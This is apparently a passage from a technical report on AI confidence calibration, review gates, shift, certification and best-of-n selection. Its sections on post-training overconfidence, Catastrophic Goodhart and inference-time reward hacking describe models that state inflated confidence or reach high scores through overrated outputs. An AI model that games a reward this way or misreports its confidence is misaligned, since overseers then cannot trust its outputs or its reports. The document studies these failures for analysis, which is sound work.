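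Opus 5 instead underestimated its scores, usually by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two attempts that scored 99.5 and 96.7, so a gate with a threshold of 90 would have sent both to a reviewer unnecessarily. But an estimator that is too low on average can still miss the worst failures. On one very large program, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated their scores at about 70 when the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

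Confidence is least reliable partway through a long task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models on research questions that took many web searches, and had them state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the final step, the average had fallen to 65%, still far above the success rate.

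The final score still ranked the attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.85. At the halfway point, no score that Li's team tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, probably because agents keep changing direction. On one benchmark, agents explicitly switched to a new approach at least once in 87% of attempts, and the average was 8.5 switches. Confidence at step 10 may therefore refer to an approach that the agent drops at step 12. On command-line coding tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes, agents switched less often and the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

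For a gate on research tasks, this means using the final score without reading it as the probability that an attempt is correct. If a team flags every finished attempt with a confidence below 90, it catches about 76% of the failures, and 88% of the attempts it flags are failures. The team can't infer those rates from the threshold and can learn them only by checking attempts against known answers.

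Models do better on short, well-defined questions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 somewhat older models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They graded confidence with the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and guessing at random among four options while always stating 25% gives 0.1875.

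Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On the unknowable questions, the better models rated their answers as guesses, with a stated confidence of about 25%, but they were right far more often, so they were underconfident. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It was one of Google's newest models in the test, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated.

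The Brier score measures more than calibration. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on how closely the stated probability matches the actual rate of correct answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Some of the difference between the models' scores on this benchmark therefore comes from how many questions they got right.

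### How training can cause overconfidence

Language models are first trained to predict text, then trained further to give answers that people or automatic checkers approve of. The first stage rewards accurate probabilities because it penalizes the model for giving too little probability to the word that actually comes next. The later training often has no such penalty. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Writing "99%" beside a guess then doesn't reduce the model's reward. If the people who rate its answers also prefer ones that sound sure, stating high confidence increases the reward.

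OpenAI saw this effect in an earlier model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities on exam questions were closely calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite other work in which training on human preferences distorted a model's internal probabilities. They also cite a benchmark on which training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions they could not answer.

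Overconfidence is not inevitable. If developers used the Brier score as a penalty, a model that is right 70% of the time would lose 0.21 on average by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would do better by stating its true accuracy. More reasoning when answering may also help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on ConfidenceBench at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The differences among the models above also suggest that developers' choices matter, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions from the same documents.

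Developers or users can also correct a score after training. If answers marked 98% are right 82% of the time, a team can read "98%" as 82%. This fixes the calibration on that kind of task but doesn't improve how the score ranks answers.

### A threshold when nearly every answer scores above 90

Sánchez's results for the harder condition show how this affects a gate. Suppose a team releases every answer with a stated confidence of at least 90 and sends the rest to a reviewer. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy in each confidence band and exclude four Fable 5 answers without a usable number.

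| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stated confidence | 123 | 118 |
| Wrong answers among them | 26 | 23 |
| Released at 90 or above | 118 | 81 |
| Wrong answers released | 22 | 9 |
| Selective risk | 18.6% | 11.1% |
| Sent to a reviewer | 5 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught | 4 | 14 |

The two models made errors at almost the same rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gate catches 4 of 26 errors, because only five answers fall below the threshold. With Fable 5, it catches 14 of 23, about twice as many as the team would find by reading 37 answers at random. The team could raise the threshold for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97 or 99, but the gate would rely on tiny differences between numbers that the model uses almost interchangeably. In the easier condition, all 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers scored 90 or above, so this gate would have sent nothing to a reviewer.

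A better confidence score saves reviewers' time. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this saving by testing 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, a system answered a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence. The team picked a confidence threshold for each system using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was for at least 76% of all audits to be correct, counting both those released unread and those clinicians reviewed.

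The expected share of right audits is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*,

where *c* is the share released, *a* is the accuracy of the released audits and *h* is the share of reviewed audits that clinicians get right. No clinicians took part. The team assumed that *h* was 90%, so every result depends on that figure.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy on the first half of the cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, however, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of audits, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. In a hospital with 10,000 audits a year, GPT-5.4 would require 960 more reviews. Sonnet 5's confidence ranked right audits above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a team cannot infer one from the other.

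Neither score was good enough to release audits without human review in serious clinical use. The formula implies an error rate of about 16% among the audits that Sonnet 5's gate released and about 22% among those that GPT-5.4's gate released.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst. It used only five different confidence values across the 750 cases, and no threshold met the target with the safety margin the team required, so people would have had to check all of its audits. A preview version of the same model had tied for first place on ConfidenceBench, so a good result on short multiple-choice questions evidently does not carry over to long medical records.

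Coarse confidence scores can waste review effort even when they rank cases well. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence had the higher AUROC, but Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. When many cases share the same confidence value, the gate has to release or review all of them together. The nearest usable threshold for Qwen gave 87.4% right audits, far above the target, so reviewers would have done more work than the target required. A comparison at a single target can therefore mislead, and Chatrath's team recommends comparing systems over a range of targets.

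### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

A team that distrusts stated confidence may instead measure agreement between repeated samples, often using *semantic entropy*. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If every sample means the same thing, the entropy is zero and the gate treats the answer as safe.

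*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on three sets of short factual questions, two of them medical. For one model, a large share of trivia answers had almost zero entropy. Many of these answers were right, but others were wrong in the same way every time.

Errors that the model repeats in every sample limit how far a stricter threshold can reduce the selective risk. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy, and 80 of those 500 are wrong. The strictest threshold still releases all 500, with an error rate of 16%, so no threshold can meet a 5% target. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. A respectable AUROC can hide the problem because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict gate depends entirely on the answers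 with the best scores.

When the team tuned thresholds to strict targets on biomedical questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy scores could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage, and the measured error rates stayed well above the targets. Part of that excess may come from the calculation, which used the model's ordinary error rate whenever a threshold released no answers. The tuning rule also used the error rate in the calibration sample directly, without the binomial bound's allowance for chance. With that allowance, the gate would more often have reported that no threshold met the target.

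As a partial remedy, Phillips's team trained a simple classifier on questions with known answers to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The classifier gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and often scored the wrong ones as riskier. Combining entropy with the classifier's score generally improved the gates, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. The remedy needs labelled examples, and the team tested it only on short answers from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

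### When the inputs change

All the results so far come from tests in which the questions stayed the same, which rarely happens in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) studied how confidence changes as test data move away from training data. They blurred, rotated and otherwise corrupted images in increasing steps, and ran similar tests on text and advertising data. Accuracy fell and calibration generally got worse. Correcting the confidence scores beforehand on uncorrupted data helped little when corruption was heavy. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best, but it also got worse as the shift grew.

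One kind of change is easier to handle than the rest. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of an error on any given input stays the same. A team can then correct for the change by *reweighting* its old labels. Each labelled case gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how common inputs like *x* were in the calibration data and *q*(*x*) is how common they are now. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, trace the idea to work by Shimodaira in 2000 and to its extension to conformal prediction by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019.

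Suppose that a team labelled 1,000 released outputs in January. Of these, 800 came from short forms and contained 8 errors, and 200 came from long forms and contained 12. The error rate was 2%. By June, 40% of the forms are short and 60% are long. A short form now gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a long one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The corrected error rate is

(8 × 0.5 + 12 × 3)/1,000 = 4%.

The error rate has doubled, although the model and the threshold have not changed and the gate is no worse on either type of form.

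Reweighting makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, because most of the June estimate depends on the 200 long forms. A standard formula for the *effective sample size*, (∑*w*)²/∑*w*², gives 500 here. Reweighting fails if June brings handwritten forms and January had none, because there are no labels to reweight. It also fails if long forms have become harder since January, because the January error counts no longer apply to them. Keeping only the best-scoring of many outputs changes the mix too, even when the inputs stay the same.

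If nobody corrects for the shift, a gate's error rate can exceed its target. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this with small models that choose from a list of options, for instance to sort customer messages by topic. They used Learn then Test to certify thresholds at a target error rate of 10%, then changed the subject matter, the frequency of each right answer or the list of options. When the gate used the model's highest option probability as its score, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. When it used a score trained to predict errors from several signals, this happened in 3 to 5 tests.

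The certificates had a confidence level of 90%, which allows about 3 failures in 27 even without any shift. The trained score therefore held up well in these tests, perhaps because its training data included two other kinds of shift. But Saeed's team states that no guarantee is possible for shifts that a team has not seen.

The team also tried to detect shifts from the stream of outputs. When the only change was how often each answer was the right one, monitoring the confidence scores missed it. Comparing the model's current mix of answers with its earlier mix caught 95% to 99% of these cases. A gate's operators can run this check without labelling any outputs.

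### When only the settings change

A score can also shift while the inputs and the trained model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies two settings that operators often change. *Quantization* stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. *Temperature* controls how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on the most likely option. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in effect squares the probabilities it would give at a temperature of 1, then rescales them to add up to 1.

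The experiments measured the *prediction sets* that conformal prediction produces for multiple-choice questions, with a target coverage of 90%, and did not involve a review gate. *Coverage* here means the share of these sets that contain the right answer, not the share of outputs above a threshold.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. Three levels of precision and four temperatures gave twelve configurations. They fixed the configuration in use at the lowest precision (4-bit) and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated the sets under each of the twelve in turn.

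| Dataset | Calibrated under the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting encyclopedia entries) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

The figures here are averages over the eight models. On MMLU-Pro, sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time contained it 64% of the time on average and about half the time in the worst case. All eight models fell short there. On the fourth dataset, which asks models to choose actions on a phone, the average stayed within a few points of the target, but six of the eight models fell below it in the worst setting.

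For example, suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and calibration has shown that the prediction set should include every option above 0.25. The set contains the first two options. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the set contains only the first. If the second option is correct, the set no longer includes the right answer, even though the model still ranks the options in the same order.

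Most of the damage in the table probably comes from temperature. Nine of the eleven other settings differ in temperature from the one in use, and only two differ in precision alone. The largest failures occurred at low temperatures, and coarser precision sometimes made them worse. The paper reports no other simple pattern. Worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14, averaged over all four temperatures in use, ranged from 0.22 for one model to 0.89 for another, so one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

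A review gate that uses token probabilities should have the same fault, though this study did not test one. In the example, a gate with a threshold of 0.75 would send the answer to a reviewer at a temperature of 1, where it scores 0.6, but release it unread at a temperature of 0.5, where it scores 0.78. The answer and its chance of being wrong are the same at both temperatures. A confidence that the model writes out as a number may respond differently, because temperature does not directly rescale that number.

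The simplest proposed remedy is to calibrate under every configuration and use the most cautious resulting threshold. This restored coverage almost everywhere but made the sets larger. It works because a more cautious threshold can only add options to a set. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a gate, where selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. A team that runs a gate does better to keep its configuration fixed and recalibrate after any change. Chatrath and colleagues build this into their procedure by requiring a new test whenever the system, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially.

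### When the right output is a refusal to certify

Organisations often want a guarantee that errors will stay below a limit and that the system will handle at least a certain share of the work without people. Liu and colleagues asked when a team can certify both under covariate shift, if it has labelled cases from the old stream but only unlabelled cases from the new one.

They proved that no method can do this in general if the team knows only a limit on the shift, for example, that no kind of input has become more than twice as common. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

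Suppose every document in a very large archive is different, and a system misreads half of them in a pattern too irregular for anyone to learn from a sample. The pattern does not show in the system's scores either. In January, documents arrive at random from the whole archive. In June, the new documents all come either from the half that the system reads correctly or from the half that it misreads. In both cases each document is at most twice as likely to arrive as before, so the bound holds.

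The team cannot tell the two Junes apart. Half of the answers in its labelled January data are marked wrong, and the June documents are unlabelled and unlike any it has checked. A method that certified a 10% error limit with half of the work automated would be correct in the first June. It would issue the same certificate in the second, where every released answer is wrong, because the evidence is the same. The only way to avoid the false certificate is to refuse to certify the limit in both cases.

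Without the minimum share, the method could meet any error limit in either June by releasing nothing. Liu's team shows that the difficulty they identify shrinks as the minimum share approaches zero.

Certification becomes possible again if the team can say more about how the inputs have changed. Liu and colleagues require the team to divide inputs into a fixed number of types before looking at the results, and to assume that the shift changes only how common each type is. Short and long forms in the earlier example would be two such types. The team can then count the types among June's unlabelled inputs, compute the weights and reuse January's labels. The assumption has to hold exactly. If June's long forms are harder than January's, the certificate is invalid, and the team may be unable to detect this from the unlabelled data.

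Even then, the amount of data needed depends on how much the organisation asks for. For each error limit there is a highest share of the work that any threshold could automate. The distance between that share and the one the organisation demands is the *slack*, *s*. Liu and colleagues summarise the smallest slack that a team can certify, leaving out constants, as

*s* ≈ (1/κ)√(β/*n*) + √(β/*m*) + ρ/κ.

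Here β is the required share, *n* is the number of labelled old cases and *m* is the number of unlabelled new ones. The last term covers the error in the estimated weights, ρ. The margin κ depends on the problem. The guarantee about errors relies on the labelled cases, while the guarantee about the share of work relies on the unlabelled ones.

Because *n* appears under a square root, halving the slack requires about four times as many labels. If a gate could automate at most 70% of the work within its error limit, certifying 65% would take roughly four times as many labelled cases as certifying 60%. The team's simulations matched this closely.

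The method is very cautious. In 1,024 simulated situations, it issued a certificate in 583 when given the true weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those certificates was false. Simpler methods without a joint guarantee failed to perform as claimed in many situations, and the one that treated its best estimates as exact clearly failed in 662 of the 1,024.

Liu and colleagues also tested a real change of inputs. They calibrated the method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied it to NewsQA, which has questions about news stories. The method did not certify any threshold. A later check suggested that no threshold could have met the error limit while automating the required share, so this result was correct and more data would not have changed it.

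A refusal means that the old labels and new inputs together cannot establish that the released outputs are good, though they may be. The team can lower the share of work it wants to automate, accept a higher error limit or label a random sample of the new outputs. Labeling a sample lets the team certify the gate again without assuming anything about the shift, but the new certificate holds only while the stream stays as it was in June.

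## Why does choosing the highest-scoring output overstate its quality?

Almost every score contains some error. An output can score highest because it is good, because its score happens to be far too high, or both. Choosing the highest-scoring output therefore favours outputs that the estimator overrates. On average, the chosen output is worse than its score suggests, even if the estimator is unbiased on randomly selected outputs. This gap grows with the number of outputs compared. The chosen output is often still better than a random one, but with some kinds of error, comparing more outputs leads to a worse choice.

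### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so it overstates the chosen option's value by that amount on average, even though each estimate on its own is unbiased.

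The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the highest-scoring one is then more often the best. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* that paper (2007) fixes a mistake in the original simulation that had made the effect look too small. In the corrected simulation, if the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. The curse is therefore strongest when the differences in quality between candidates are small compared with the error in their scores. This can easily happen with best-of-n, since Zhou's team found that some scores were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

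The outputs in a best-of-n batch usually differ somewhat in quality. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the score is their sum. These are the averages for the output with the highest score:

| Outputs generated | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
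| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Half of the winner's score is quality and half is lucky error, because quality accounts for half of the variance in the scores. This share is the score's *reliability*, λ. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overstatement for the best of *n* outputs as

√(*V*(1 − λ)) × *m*ₙ,

where *V* is the variance of the error and *m*ₙ is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten outputs *m*ₙ is 1.54, so the overstatement here is √0.5 × 1.54, or about 1.1. If all the outputs are equally good, λ is 0, and with three of them the formula gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85.

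True quality rises with each row of the table, so overstatement alone doesn't make the choice worse. A team that generates 100 outputs still gets a better one than a team that generates ten. The harm comes when a team treats the winner's score as its true quality. For example, a team that needs a quality of 2 may release a best-of-ten winner that scores 2.2, although its expected quality is only 1.1.

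Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score towards a prior estimate of how good such options usually are. In the example above, this halves every score. When all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking doesn't change their order, so the same output ranks first but its quality estimate is more accurate. A different output can rank first if some scores are more reliable than others. For instance, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6.

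Shrinking turns an unbiased score into a calibrated one. The original score is unbiased because outputs with a true quality of 1 score 1 on average, but it is not calibrated because outputs that score 2 have an average quality of 1. A score that was calibrated on the generator's outputs for each task would not overstate the winner's quality. Calibration across a mixture of tasks is not enough. In the earlier example with easy and impossible tasks, keeping the best of 100 outputs raised the selective risk from 1.1% to 39%.

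### When a longer search makes the choice worse

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous. But suppose that 1 output in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless but earns it the highest possible score. For example, an essay might contain a phrase the estimator overrates. Best-of-n picks such an output whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column below adds this flaw to the normal example, counting a flawed output as 0, the quality of an average output.

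| Outputs generated | Chance that the winner is flawed | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The quality of the highest-scoring output peaks when there are somewhere between 100 and 200 outputs to choose from, then falls as the number grows. With 10,000 outputs, picking the highest-scoring one is no better than picking at random, and it would be worse if the flawed outputs caused actual harm.

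An ordinary test of the score would barely reveal the problem. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and the score ranks every good output above every bad one, except for these flawed outputs, which it ranks above all the good ones. If they make up 0.2% of the bad outputs, the AUROC is 0.998. A random test set of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of them, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is bad 63% of the time.

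Like a strict gate, best-of-*n* depends on how well the score works at the top of the ranking, which counts for little in an AUROC or an average error. With 1,000 outputs, the winner's score is on average at the top 0.1% of everything the generator could produce. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves that when a score has a limited number of levels, the chance that the winner is right approaches the share of right answers among outputs at the highest level that ever occurs. This happens as *n* grows, and how well the score works at lower levels stops mattering.

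For scores without an upper limit, the outcome depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied outputs that score above a threshold *t* as *t* rises without limit, which closely resembles best-of-n with a very large *n*. They assumed that the score is quality plus an independent error, and proved two opposite results:

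- If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the average of all outputs. Extreme selection gains nothing.
- If the error has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs rises without limit.

A normal error meets the condition for the second result, while an error whose chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* of 1 or more, meets the condition for the first. This heavy-tailed error has a variance of 0.75, slightly less than that of the normal error in the earlier example, but its chance of exceeding 10 is 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 10²³ for the normal error. Among 1,000 outputs, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically around 11, while quality seldom goes above 3 or 4. The output with the largest error will therefore usually score highest,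 and its quality is close to that of a random draw. With normal errors, a very high score is easier to reach through a combination of good quality and a positive error, so part of the score reflects quality.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. One 7-billion-parameter reward model gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 short texts from a chat model, which suggests light-tailed errors. This is only mildly reassuring. A sample of 16,000 would probably not include a flaw that occurs once in a million outputs, and the second result also requires quality and error to be independent, which the team thinks is probably false.

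Training against a flawed score can fail more severely than selecting by it. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the score has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score by very occasionally producing a wildly overrated output, while its behaviour hardly changes. Best-of-*n* can choose only among the *n* outputs drawn. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-*n*'s average score can grow no faster than a power of log *n*, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but none as heavy as 1/*x*³. The paper concludes that best-of-*n* avoids the severe form of the failure. The bound limits only the score, so true quality can still fall while the score climbs slowly.

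Tails matter in the same way when answers are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both groups have normal scores, with means μ_c for right answers and μ_w for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with *n* and eventually falls towards zero. The team's estimate of where the wrong answers catch up is

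*n*\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Going from one output to two improves accuracy exactly when the AUROC for answers to that question is above 0.5. At large *n*, the effect on accuracy depends on the tails of the score distributions. Suppose that right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of all answers are right. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the AUROC is 0.73 and *n*\* is about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the AUROC is 0.71 and *n*\* is about 7. Two scores with nearly the same AUROC can therefore allow very different amounts of search. Yano and colleagues present *n*\* as a rough scale, and it is too low in both cases because the approximation behind it exaggerates how extreme the best of a small sample is. Calculated directly, the crossing is at tens of thousands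 of outputs for the first score and around 50 for the second.

### The ceiling for pass/fail checkers

Many systems generate answers until one passes a checker, such as a set of software tests or an LLM judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when the checker passes some wrong answers, accuracy has an upper limit, however many answers the system generates.

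Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*, that the checker passes right answers with probability *t*, and that it passes wrong ones with probability *f*. An attempt is right and passes with probability *pt*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. If it fails, the system tries again with the same probabilities, so earlier failures change nothing. Whenever an answer finally passes, the chance that it is right is therefore

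*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they do not make the passing answer more trustworthy. With a checker that passes every right answer (*t* = 1) and 5% of wrong ones, the results are:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Chance that a passing answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
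| 1% | 17% |

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 20 here. On the hardest problems in the table (*p* = 1%), the odds start at 1 to 99, so passing the check raises them only to about 1 to 5. For 95% of passing answers to be right on these problems, the checker could pass no more than about 1 in 1,900 wrong answers.

Iyengar gives the matching formula for a limited budget. With *s* for the chance that any one attempt passes, a system that makes up to *n* attempts ends with a right answer with probability

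(*pt*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ).

Iyengar also shows that the system's chance of finding a right answer is at most *n* times *f* lower than it would be with a perfect checker, one that never passes a wrong answer. A trial with few attempts can therefore make a flawed checker look perfect. Suppose that *p* and *f* are both 0.1% and *t* is 1. With ten attempts, the system finds a right answer 1% of the time, almost as often as with a perfect checker. With 1,000 attempts, it does so 43% of the time, compared with 63% for a perfect checker. With 10,000 attempts, the figures are 50% and nearly 100%.

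Real workloads mix easy and hard problems, and this mixture fills the accepted pile with errors as attempts continue. Easy problems leave the queue early, usually with right answers. The problems that remain are mostly hard ones, on which a passing answer is much more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on short programming tasks. They counted 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts right, and 42% as hard, with 13% right. The tests passed every right program and 25% of wrong ones. With those values, the share of wrong programs among those that pass depends on the attempt:

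| Attempt on which a program passes | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 42% |
| Third | 58% |
| Fourth | 62% |

If the system keeps trying each task until a program passes the tests, 72% of tasks end with a correct program, up from 56% after a single attempt. But 28% end with a wrong program that passed the tests, up from 11%. Even if computing is free, the best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after the second attempt, because most programs that pass on the third attempt are wrong. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, the system should not attempt the tasks at all.

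The false-pass rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A team that measured *f* with an old generator therefore cannot assume that it still holds for a new one. Iyengar's result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models do worse with an imperfect checker, because Iyengar divided false passes by all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divided them by all programs that passed. A strong model writes few wrong programs, so few of its passing programs are wrong even if its mistakes pass easily.

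Asking more judges helps only if it raises *t*/*f*. One of Iyengar's tests compared a single verdict from an LLM judge, picked at random from eight, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority vote raised the pass rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges voted to accept, so further votes mostly confirmed the mistake. The majority vote did help on hard science questions, where it cut the pass rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right ones by 7%.

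### When true quality must turn down

With a pass/fail checker, more attempts cannot raise accuracy on a single problem above a ceiling, but they do not lower it. More attempts can lower accuracy when a ranking score selects the output. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to describe every way true quality can change as selection becomes stronger.

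They first replace each score by its percentile *u* among all the outputs the generator could produce, so that *u* runs evenly from 0 to 1. Let *r*(*u*) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile *u*. The winner of best-of-n has a percentile with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as *n* grows. Its expected true quality is

*F*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *r*(*u*) *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*.

Their theorem covers any selection method with a single strength setting θ, under two conditions. First, a stronger setting must shift probability towards higher scores, in the sense that the ratio of its density to any weaker setting's density rises with the score. Second, the rate at which the log density changes with θ must rise continuously with the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The theorem also requires true quality to be bounded and non-negative. It then states that, as θ increases, expected true quality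 either moves in only one direction or reverses direction exactly once.

If *r* is also smooth near both ends of the ranking, its slopes there determine which of four curves appears:

| Curve as *n* grows | Quality at the bottom of the ranking | Quality at the top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with score, or is level | Rises with score, or is level |
| Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") | Rises with score | Falls with score |
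| Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") | Falls with score | Rises with score |
| Steady decline | Falls with score, or is level | Falls with score, or is level |

The theorem's claim that expected quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows is too broad as stated. Suppose that true quality is 1 for outputs between the 40th and 60th score percentiles and for those above the 95th, and 0 for all others. This example meets every condition of the theorem, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring of *n* outputs is 0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It is 0.250 for one output, 0.298 for two, 0.289 for four and 0.307 for six, so the curve rises, falls and rises again, which the proof doesn't account for. The claim does hold when *r* itself changes direction at most once along the ranking, for example when quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it.

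The result that matters most for a shortlist still holds without that restriction. For large *n*, almost every winner comes from the very top of the ranking. If true quality falls as the score rises there, expected quality must eventually decline towards the quality of the highest-scoring outputs, regardless of the shape of *r* at lower scores. If quality keeps rising all the way to the top, this decline need not happen.

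As the system searches more outputs, the quality of the one it selects can fall from its peak and still be better than with no selection. Suppose that an output's true quality equals its score percentile up to 0.9 and then falls steadily to 0.6 at the top. A single random output has an average quality of 0.48. The average for the highest-scoring output peaks at 0.76 when it is chosen from eight, drops to 0.63 when it is chosen from 100, and approaches 0.6 as the number of outputs, *n*, grows. At that limit, more than half of the peak gain from selection is lost. Experiments are needed to show how far quality falls in real systems and where it peaks.

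### Loops that keep only measured gains

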